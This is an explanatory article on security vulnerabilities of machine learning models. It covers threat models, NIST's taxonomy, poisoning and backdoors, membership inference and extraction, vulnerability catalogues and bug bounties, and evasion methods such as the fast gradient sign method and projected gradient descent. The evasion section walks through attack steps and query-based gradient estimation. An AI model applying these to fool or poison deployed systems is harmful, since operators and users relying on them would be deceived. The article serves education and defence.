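# Security vulnerabilities of machine learning models: evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model extraction

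## Models, attackers and what an attack can break

A vulnerability in a machine learning model is a weakness in what the model has learned from data, and an attacker can exploit it even when the software around the model has no bugs. The same weaknesses occur in military models, spam filters, face recognition, medical models and chatbots. In 2023 the Alan Turing Institute's *Call for proposals* on machine learning model vulnerabilities invited academics and companies to help write a report on weaknesses in the models that defence organisations develop and use. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which the British Foreign Office commissioned, examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation and trust between states.

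### What a model is

Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* defines machine learning as the study of statistical algorithms that learn tasks from data instead of executing explicit instructions. Learning produces a model, which is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x and returns an output. The parameters θ are the numbers that the learning process sets.

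A hypothetical company sells a spam filter. Its customers' mail servers send each incoming message to the filter over the internet, and the filter returns the estimated probability that the message is spam. A real filter has many parameters, but this one uses only the number of links in the message, k, and whether the sender is unknown to the recipient, u (1 for unknown, 0 for known). It computes a score s = 1.2k + 2u − 3 and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A message with three links from an unknown sender gets s = 2.6 and p = 0.931.

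Nobody typed in the parameters 1.2, 2 and −3. The company collected a training set of messages, each with a label ("spam" or "legitimate"), and ran an algorithm that searched for parameters with a small loss. The loss is a number for how wrong an output is. For a classifier like this one it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the three-link message is spam, the loss is −ln(0.931), about 0.07. If it is a newsletter that the recipient had asked for, the loss is −ln(0.069), about 2.67. Training means reducing the average loss over all n training examples,

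L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and ℓ is the loss on that example. The formula has no term for who supplied the examples or why. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change θ, and the finished θ may carry traces of the particular examples that produced it.

After training, the company fixes the parameters and deploys the filter behind an interface, where new messages arrive without labels. Before release, developers normally measure the filter's accuracy on messages kept out of the training set. That figure is a fair guide to how the filter will handle similar ordinary mail, but a poor guide to how it will handle messages written to defeat it. Some operators also continue training after release, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* calls continual learning. A filter that retrains every night on whatever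 its customers have marked as spam is in training and deployment at once, and an outsider with a mail account can contribute to its training set.

The spam filter is a predictive model, which returns a label or a number. Generative models produce new content, such as text or images, that resembles their training data. A large language model is still a function with parameters. It takes text as input and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict the next token in text from the internet. They then usually fine-tune it (continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples) and adjust it further using human judgements of its answers.

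Different organisations often carry out these steps, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One firm gathers the data and trains the base model, another adapts it, and a third builds a product on top. A weakness in the base model can reach every product built on it, and each product can add weaknesses of its own, for example by connecting the model to a company's private documents.

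### Threat models

Whether the spam filter is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Suppose a fraudster wants a false invoice to reach the accounts department of one company. She knows that the filter returns a probability, but not how the filter calculates it. She can reword the message freely as long as she keeps the bank details, and she can test a hundred versions a day through her own customer account. Without the account, she would have to guess which wording would get through. If she had a copy of the filter's parameters, she could work out its response to any wording on her own computer, without sending the company any queries.

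With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly to include knowledge of the training data, the architecture (the layout of the computation) and the settings that govern training. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Researchers call anything in between grey-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, or has data drawn from the same source as the training set. Few real attackers have full white-box knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that it is a very strong assumption. The assumption is still useful for testing, because a defence that holds against someone who knows everything about it should also hold against someone who knows less, while the reverse can't be assumed.

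Black-box access can reveal more or less about a model. A filter that returns "0.931" gives an attacker more to work with than one that returns only "spam", because small changes in the number reveal whether a new wording helped. Public information also helps attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre warns that an operator who announces which open model it has fine-tuned makes it easier for an attacker to develop an attack on that open model and then try it on the fine-tuned version. The open model is then a surrogate model, one that the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. The Centre advises operators to weigh the benefits of publishing such details against the help they give attackers. Keeping the details secret makes attacks harder but does not remove any weakness in the model.

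As for what an attacker can do, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models. Five are powers:

- control over part of the training data
- control over the model's parameters
- control over the inputs at deployment
- control over the source code of the learning algorithm
- query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions

The remaining item, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels, such as a spammer whose messages reach the training set only after the company's staff have labelled them. For generative models, the list also includes control over resources, such as web pages or documents that the model takes in while running.

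CyBOK's *Security and Privacy of AI* (2023) distinguishes between passive adversaries, who observe a model's updates during training and draw inferences from them, and active adversaries, who change how they take part in training. An operator who looks only for signs of tampering will miss passive adversaries.

### Availability, integrity and confidentiality

Security analysts commonly sort attacks by the property they break. Availability means that users can get timely and reliable service. An attacker could break it by adding a large amount of spam full of phrases from ordinary business mail to the spam filter's training set. The retrained filter would block so many legitimate messages that customers would switch it off. Integrity means that the system does what its owner intends. The fraudster breaks it when the filter lets her invoice into the inbox as legitimate mail. Confidentiality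 means that secrets stay secret. An outsider breaks it by working out from the filter's answers that a certain lawyer's email was in the training set.

The availability and integrity examples both end in wrong predictions, but the NIST scheme separates them by how widespread the errors are. Poisoning that degrades a model across the board counts as an attack on availability, because a filter that is wrong about everything is no more useful than having no filter. Poisoning that changes the result for a few chosen inputs counts as an attack on integrity. Broad damage usually shows up in routine measurements of accuracy, while a filter that errs on one invoice in a million messages still looks accurate in every statistic the company keeps.

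Generative models gave attackers a further goal, which Vassilev and colleagues call misuse enablement. The attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs. If someone gets a chatbot to write a false invoice against its developer's rules, the invoice harms whoever receives it, even though the service is still running and no secret has leaked.

The harm from any of these breaches depends on the system and procedures around the model. The National Cyber Security Centre therefore tells designers to work out how a jump in the model's error rate would affect the wider system, and to plan how they would detect it, since they cannot rely on the model's own output to reveal it. For example, if a spam filter misses an email giving false bank details for a supplier, the accounts department can still catch the fraud by phoning the supplier before paying.

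### The NIST taxonomy as a map

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance and covers only a selection of a very large literature. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks, on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. They classify each attack by the stage at which it happens, the property it breaks, the capabilities it needs and the attacker's knowledge. The main attacks on predictive models fit this scheme as follows.

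| Attack | Stage | Property broken | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input so that the model gets it wrong | Deployment | Integrity | Control over the input, plus either knowledge of the model or queries |
| Indiscriminate data poisoning: corrupting the training set to degrade the model generally | Training | Availability | Control over part of the training data |
| Targeted poisoning: corrupting the training set to change a few chosen predictions | Training | Integrity | Control over part of the training data |
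| Backdoor: planting behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Control over training data and later inputs, or over the model or its code |
| Energy-latency attack: sending inputs that cost unusual time or power to process | Deployment | Availability | Queries |
| Membership inference: deciding whether a record was in the training data | Deployment | Privacy (of the data) | Usually queries |
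| Model extraction: rebuilding a model from its answers | Deployment | Privacy (of the model) | Queries |

Most of this table applies to the spam filter at some stage. While the company is collecting mail for training, anyone whose messages reach the mailboxes it uses can add examples to the training set. With enough examples, an attacker might make the filter less accurate overall or train it to pass everything from one sender. She might also train it to pass any message containing an unusual phrase, then use that phrase months later. If the company started with a downloaded model, the supplier controlled the original parameters and could have trained the model to respond to the phrase in the same way, without touching the company's data.

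Once the filter is in service, its parameters are fixed and attackers work through its interface. In evasion, the fraudster rewrites her invoice until it passes. In membership inference, a customer who has obtained another firm's private email submits it and checks the returned probability for signs that the filter was trained on it. In model extraction, a competitor submits many thousands of messages, records the answers and uses them to train its own filter. Extraction can also help with evasion, because anyone who has the copy can read its parameters and plan attacks on the original with close to white-box knowledge.

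Some attacks belong to more than one category. The NIST index lists prompt injection, in which an attacker overrides a language model's instructions with her own text, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because she can use that text to request almost anything the system can do.

Government agencies have begun to use the scheme as a common reference. NIST gives each class an identifier (evasion is NISTAML.022, membership inference NISTAML.033). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) matched the risks in its guidance on AI supply chains to the NIST taxonomy, and released the guidance jointly with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency.

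### Model extraction and the word "privacy"

The table follows NIST in filing both membership inference and model extraction under privacy. This may puzzle readers from outside the field, because membership inference can expose a person, for instance by revealing that a patient took part in a study of a rare disease, whereas model extraction exposes the company's filter. Vassilev and colleagues explain that traditional cybersecurity would use the term "confidentiality", but researchers on machine learning attacks have tended to use "privacy" for secrets about both the model and the data. The National Cyber Security Centre's principles follow the same custom, defining a privacy attack as any attempt to get confidential information out of a model by querying it.

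Grouping membership inference with model extraction makes some sense, since both attacks usually work through queries and limiting queries hinders both. The grouping fails for the main mathematical defence, differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a stated amount. This limits membership inference by definition. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, as Vassilev and colleagues note, because it protects the training records but doesn't prevent someone from copying the model's behaviour. A competitor could copy an entire spam filter trained with differential privacy without violating the guarantee.

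*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) avoids the difficulty by classifying attacks according to their direction between data and models. Poisoning runs from data to model, membership inference runs from model to data, and extraction has its own class, from model to model. Oddly, the scheme puts jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to bypass its safety rules, in the same class as poisoning, although a jailbreak leaves the parameters unchanged. It also gives little space to evasion, on the grounds that other surveys cover it. NIST's stages and access requirements are more useful to an operator deciding what to guard and when, while Wang and Luan's scheme is better suited to tracing how one attack leads to another.

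Sources agree less on which attacks the subject covers than on how to classify them. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Even so, their list of attacker capabilities includes control over source code, and their extraction techniques include recovering a model from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions. Other bodies define the subject more broadly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), in guidelines on secure AI development, counted hardware, software, workflows and supply chains among the components that adversarial machine learning exploits. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the British agency has since set out seven classes of attack, including attacks on model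 hardware.

What counts as a repair depends on whether an attack exploits the model itself or the system around it. A thief who copies the spam filter's parameters from a badly configured server gets much the same thing as a competitor who rebuilds the filter from its answers, but correcting the server's settings stops only the thief.

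## What makes a vulnerability belong to the model rather than its software

A model vulnerability is a weakness in what the model has learned, so it should remain after any repair to the surrounding software. One can test a suspected case by imagining that an engineer replaces the whole program with one that runs on sound hardware and returns exactly the same output for every possible input. If the attack still works, the weakness belongs to the model; otherwise, it was in the software or the hardware.

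Suppose the spam filter, with its score s = 1.2k + 2u − 3, blocks every message whose spam probability is above 0.5. A fraudster, who is an unknown sender, first puts three links in her invoice, and the filter blocks it with a spam probability of 0.931. She then removes the links and types the bank details into the text. The score falls to −1 and the probability to 0.269, so the invoice passes. It would also pass if the engineer's new program, or a clerk with pencil and paper, calculated the score. If instead the old program had crashed on very long subject lines and let those messages through unchecked, the new program would fix the flaw without any change to the parameters.

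Ordinary mistakes also survive the replacement, so surviving it is not enough to make a mistake a vulnerability. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security engineers, lawyers and officials, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) use a standard definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions that lets someone violate a written or unwritten security policy. They admit that this distinction is hard to make for machine learning. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may or may not be trying to attack it.

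The replacement test also doesn't show that training caused the weakness. A competitor can copy the spam filter by querying it, and could do so just as easily if a programmer had chosen the numbers 1.2, 2 and −3 by hand. Extraction passes the test when the attacker uses the model's answers, but not when the attacker reads the parameters from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions, because those would change with the hardware.

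### Hard cases

Developers share models as files, and some file formats can carry program code along with the parameters. In September 2026 HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* described a flaw in MLflow, a tool for storing and loading models, that let a malicious model file run code on the computer of whoever loaded it. Such an attack succeeds before the model makes any predictions. The flaw is a software vulnerability, even though the attacker delivers the code in a model file, because the engineer's copy would reproduce the model's outputs without that code.

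A weak random number generator is harder to place. Training uses random numbers to set the initial parameters and shuffle the examples, among other things. They usually come from an algorithm that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence, so anyone who knows the seed and the algorithm can compute the whole sequence. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined popular machine learning frameworks and found insecure choices, such as seeds taken from a fixed string or the system clock. An attacker can exploit a weakness of this kind or tamper with a library that supplies the numbers. The damage depends on what the numbers are for:

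- If the attacker controls the order of the training examples, she can reduce accuracy, make the model less fair to some groups or plant a backdoor. The result is in the parameters, so the engineer's copy inherits it. A software flaw has caused a model vulnerability.
- If participants in joint training add random noise to hide their private updates, an attacker who can predict the noise can subtract it. A true update of 0.40 sent as 1.70 is no secret to someone who knows that the noise was 1.30. This leak happens during training, through the software.
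- If a tester uses random noise to certify that a model resists small changes to its inputs, altered noise can produce a false certificate. The model is no weaker than before, but its owner has been misled about how strong it is.

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool that replaces insecure random functions in the PyTorch framework with safer but moderately slower ones. Correcting the generator protects later training runs, but the company would still have to retrain or discard a model that already contains a backdoor.

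Suppose an attacker flips one bit in the memory of the computer running the spam filter. If that bit stores the sign of the parameter 2, the parameter becomes −2, and an unknown sender now makes a message look less suspicious. For the original three-link invoice, p drops from 0.931 to 0.198. The parameter has changed, but not through learning, and a fresh copy of the original function on working hardware would block the invoice again. The fault therefore belongs to the hardware, although its effect depends on the model, since flipping the last bit of the same parameter would hardly matter.

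Compression can create a weakness even when nothing is faulty. Companies often store parameters at lower precision so that a model runs faster and needs less memory. If the spam company rounds its parameters to whole numbers, the score becomes s = k + 2u − 3. A message with three links from a known sender, which the full model blocked at p = 0.646, now gets exactly 0.5 and passes. A perfect copy of the compressed filter also passes it, so the weakness belongs to the compressed model, which is a slightly different function from the original. The test has to be applied to the model that the company deploys, because testing the original would never find this weakness.

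### The argument that models cannot be patched

A software company that learns of a bug normally corrects the code and sends out an update. The argument that model vulnerabilities are different has four steps:

1. A model's behaviour comes from data and optimisation, not from rules that someone wrote.
2. So there is no faulty line to correct.
3. Retraining the model against one attack leaves it open to others.
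4. So developers can manage the weakness but cannot remove it.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, takes a strong version of this view. It published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Attackers can force these classifiers to make errors, which the centre calls "a vulnerability in the algorithm". It holds that an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always fool it.

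The least controversial step is that a model's behaviour comes from data. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI* that developers can change a model's decision rules only indirectly, through its training. Developers can still control the behaviour, though, and its origin in data may matter less for security than it seems. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the main catalogues of software flaws, argues in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* that most weaknesses are forms of insecure behaviour, whether they come from design, code, configuration or data. On that view, a model can behave insecurely just as other components can.

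The spam filter has no faulty line of code to correct, and changing its parameters to catch the fraudster's invoice without links would also block harmless messages. Raising the parameter for unknown senders from 2 to 3.1 gives the invoice p = 0.525, but the filter would then block every first message from a stranger, including those from new customers. Raising the constant from −3 to −1.9 would also catch the invoice, but a harmless message with two links from a known sender would go from p = 0.354 to p = 0.622 and be blocked. Musser and colleagues warn that real models can have the same problem, since retraining may be expensive, may lower performance on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible at all.

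The objection is that a repair need not change the parameters. The spam company could hold every message containing new bank details until someone has checked them. It could also stop returning exact probabilities, which would make the filter harder to copy. Changes of this kind have stopped particular attacks on real products. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a GitLab flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. It lists only versions before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, in their respective series, as affected. Language models in general remain open to prompt injection, and the weakness in the learned function may well survive such a fix, but the attacker can no longer use it to get the private issue.

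Sinha, Grimes and colleagues observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that researchers have studied adversarial examples in image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness. This is evidence about the methods tried so far, not proof that no method will work. Retraining can also be worthwhile without fully removing a flaw. If it doubles the number of queries an attacker needs, some attackers will give up. Ordinary patches leave other bugs behind too, but they come with a way to be confident that the particular flaw is gone, which retraining usually lacks.

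Permanent flaws also exist outside machine learning, and Sinha and colleagues give two examples from conventional security. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which determines how internet traffic is routed between networks, is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. In both cases, defenders block known exploits where they can, make attacks require more resources, and add further layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for models, and note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them.

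These objections still allow a narrower argument, that developers can often block a particular attack on a particular product but have much less success removing the general weakness from the model. The difference from conventional software is one of degree. Most software flaws have a feasible fix, often a small one, while many of the best-known model flaws have none. Musser and colleagues expect this to make organisations more likely to keep running systems they know are vulnerable.

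### How vulnerability catalogues cope

Security teams track ordinary flaws with two catalogues. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each specific flaw in a product an identifier, so everyone can tell which flaw an update fixes. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the general kinds of weakness behind such flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to explore how this system might adapt if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers.

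It is difficult to attribute a vulnerability to one model because the same weakness can occur in nearly every model of a given kind. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes giving a model a CVE only if it failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and if the flaw is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks that almost no model flaw meets both conditions. Its possible exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because users can identify the bad file and stop using it.

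NVIDIA releases models itself, so it has an interest in who is held responsible, but its point about usefulness is good. A security team could not act on an identifier that meant only "image classifiers can be fooled". NVIDIA is less convincing when it claims that the model is only working as designed and the application is at fault. It compares the model to a database that correctly runs a malicious query passed on by a carelessly written application. But the database did what its developers specified, whereas nobody wanted a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit. The application's developer also can't simply filter out altered signs, because recognising signs correctly was the model's purpose.

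Practice so far is close to NVIDIA's position. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should receive identifiers, and the working group behind it stressed that most problems arise in applications of models. Some flaws exploited through adversarial inputs still get CVEs. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric sign-in, that let a local attacker use adversarial inputs to pass as someone else. The weakness concerned a recognition mechanism, but the identifier is for Windows, the product that users can update.

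CWE has had an entry for adversarial inputs, number 1039, since 2018. MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* suggests mitigations that include training on adversarial examples, combining several models, giving less detailed outputs and calling in a human when the model is uncertain. MITRE doesn't promise that these will eliminate the problem. Few people seem to use the entry, as cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039* lists only three CVEs under it.

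In April 2026 MITRE added a category for weaknesses specific to AI. Its four members are adversarial inputs, failure to check a generative model's output, prompt injection, and insecure settings for running a model. Poisoning and model extraction have no entry of their own. MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit, and that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities describe ordinary software flaws. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable type of attack as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific implementation of it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE.

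The AI Vulnerability Database, a specialist catalogue, is also small. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports of concrete cases. The database covers ethics and performance as well as security. One report describes a language model that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country, which is a real defect but occurs without an attacker.

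### Bug bounties and disclosure policies

Many companies publish a policy on how outsiders should report security flaws, and some pay for reports through a bug bounty. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors, which they drew from the market research firm Gartner's product lists. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of them (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, and these differed a good deal in what they would accept:

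| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small (only five concern adversarial examples), but they don't suggest that vendors refuse reports just because a weakness lies in the model. Extraction and jailbreaking can both work through the learned function alone, yet vendors usually accept reports of extraction and exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept extraction reports because their own intellectual property is at risk. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

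Only two vendors justified an exclusion by saying that they could not patch the problem, while eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five said that the problem could not be reproduced reliably. OpenAI, one of the two, argued that model safety issues suit bug bounties poorly because developers cannot fix them directly. Anthropic instead expanded its bounty to look for universal jailbreaks, reasoning that safeguards improve with testing.

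A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 rewarded them like any other flaw, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

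Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against AI-specific vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". It doesn't define "model flaws" or mention prompt injection.

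The Act requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks, so a provider that cannot remove a weakness can still comply by managing it well. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

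## Evasion: inputs built to be misclassified

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model as it is and alters the input. The fraudster who took the links out of her invoice was evading the spam filter. Most research on evasion uses images. The attacker starts with an image x that the model labels correctly as y, and looks for a small change d that makes the label wrong:

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

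Here f returns a label, and the altered input x + d is an adversarial example. The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Some researchers instead look for the smallest change that alters the label. *DeepFool* (2015) uses the size of that change to measure a classifier's robustness at x.

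### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker changes them by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0. Researchers commonly measure such a change in four ways, all of which they call norms, though the last is not strictly one.

| Norm | What it measures | Size here |
|---|---|---:|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one feature | 0.04 |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.05 |
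| ℓ1 | The total of all changes, ignoring signs | 0.07 |
| ℓ0 | The number of features changed | 2 |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can alter every pixel a little, while an ℓ0 budget of 2 lets her turn two pixels from black to white.

Researchers use a small norm as a proxy for a change to the input that a person would not notice. The norm is easy to calculate for thousands of images, and keeping it small lets researchers assume that the correct label has stayed the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies this proxy by the precision of the data. Digital images often store 256 levels of brightness, so a classifier should not change its answer over differences smaller than 1/255 (about 0.004) of the brightness range.

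Larger budgets depend on a judgement about what people can see. People can still read MNIST's handwritten digits, which are almost pure black and white, after changes of 0.25 per pixel, though changes that large would be obvious in most photographs. Above 0.5 the test becomes meaningless, because an attacker could turn every image a uniform grey. The norm can also be too strict. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel gives a large norm, though hardly anyone would notice. Even so, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this definition.

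### Ordinary errors, changing data and wasted energy

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes mistakes on inputs that nobody designed to fool the model. A low error rate on ordinary inputs is little evidence that a model resists evasion, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found with MNIST in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. One of their networks got 1.54% of ordinary test digits wrong, but changes designed to fool it, averaging about 0.06 per pixel, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made digits hardly readable to people, yet about half were still classified correctly.

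Accuracy can also fall without an attack, because ordinary data changes. If businesses start putting more links in their invoices, the spam filter will block more legitimate mail. Retraining on recent mail usually helps with this. It is less effective against an attacker, who can study the retrained filter and adapt again. In practice, ordinary change and attacks are hard to separate, since evasion by spammers is one reason that mail changes.

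Energy-latency attacks increase the energy or time a model needs to produce an answer, though the answer may still be correct. They have almost no effect on the spam filter, which performs the same few operations on every message. A language model, however, runs once for each token it writes, so a prompt that draws a reply of 2,000 tokens needs about a hundred times as many runs as one that draws 20. Enough of these prompts could slow the service for everyone. Operators can limit the damage by capping reply length or each customer's computing time.

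### Why many small changes add up

A linear model with 1,000 features might compute a score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, where every weight wᵢ is either 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker can move each feature by 0.01, she lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each move reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and together they reduce it by 1.0. If the score was 0.8, the probability given by the logistic function falls from 0.69 to 0.45, and with a threshold of 0.5 the predicted class changes.

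If she had chosen the direction of each move by coin toss, most of the effects would have cancelled out. The typical shift (the standard deviation) would be 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A shift of 1.0 would be more than 30 standard deviations from the average, so a developer who tests the model with random noise will almost certainly never see one.

Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, an attack that changes each of n features by ε shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with the number of features, even though the budget ε for each feature stays the same. Models with more features may have smaller weights, but even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps the random shift constant, the deliberate shift still grows with √n. The spam filter has only two features, so the fraudster could not add up many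 small changes and had to remove whole links. A linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s was much easier to fool, with its error rate rising from 1.6% to 99% under a budget of 0.25 per pixel.

### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the attacker cannot determine it from a single weight. She can instead use the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss L rises as each input feature increases. She keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

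Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances of evasion to 1988. In 2004, researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently developed gradient attacks on more complex models.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's internal structure. They allowed their attack only to add keywords, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one can corrupt the file. With 500 malicious and 500 harmless files to work with, they found that adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector.

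Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, partly because of a weakness in the attack. It relied on the networks' gradients, which were close to zero over large regions and so gave it no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues changed the attack so that it also made each file more like known harmless ones, it succeeded far more often.

The other group, Szegedy and colleagues, worked on images and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They found a change that was hard to see for every sample and every network they studied. The search was slow because it had to solve an optimisation problem for each image.

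A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The fast gradient sign method treats the network as roughly linear near x and uses the gradient of the loss as the weights. If three features have gradients of 3, −0.2 and 0.5 and each can change by at most 0.01, the attacker changes them by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. The loss should rise by about 0.01 × (3 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.037. With a limit of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

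Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea and found evidence against it. Original images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The one-step method can still work on such a network because the loss only has to rise overall. The linear model shows how small changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why neural networks fail.

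Because the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to take several small steps and recalculate it after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the standard way of doing this:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any feature that has exceeded the budget back to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and steps of 2. For a pixel with an original brightness of 100, the attack might run as follows:

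1. The attacker picks a random starting point within the budget, which puts the pixel at 103.
2. She calculates the gradient for the whole image and moves every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. This pixel goes to 105.
3. She repeats the calculation and the move. After two more moves in the same direction the pixel would be at 109, but the budget only allows 92 to 108, so she sets it to 108.
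4. She continues for a fixed number of steps. If the label is still correct, she can start again from another random point.

Mądry and colleagues tried this on a network they had trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. It classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. A developer who tested it only with the one-step method would have overestimated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

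Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better one might find errors that it missed. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and reached very similar losses each time. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

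### Attacks without the parameters

An attacker with black-box access can't calculate the gradient, but she can estimate it if the model returns a score. In the linear model with 1,000 features, she could raise one feature by 0.01 and see the score go from 0.8 to 0.801. Dividing the change in score, 0.001, by 0.01 gives that feature's weight, 0.1. Repeating this for every feature takes 1,001 queries, including one for the original input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same procedure would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step.

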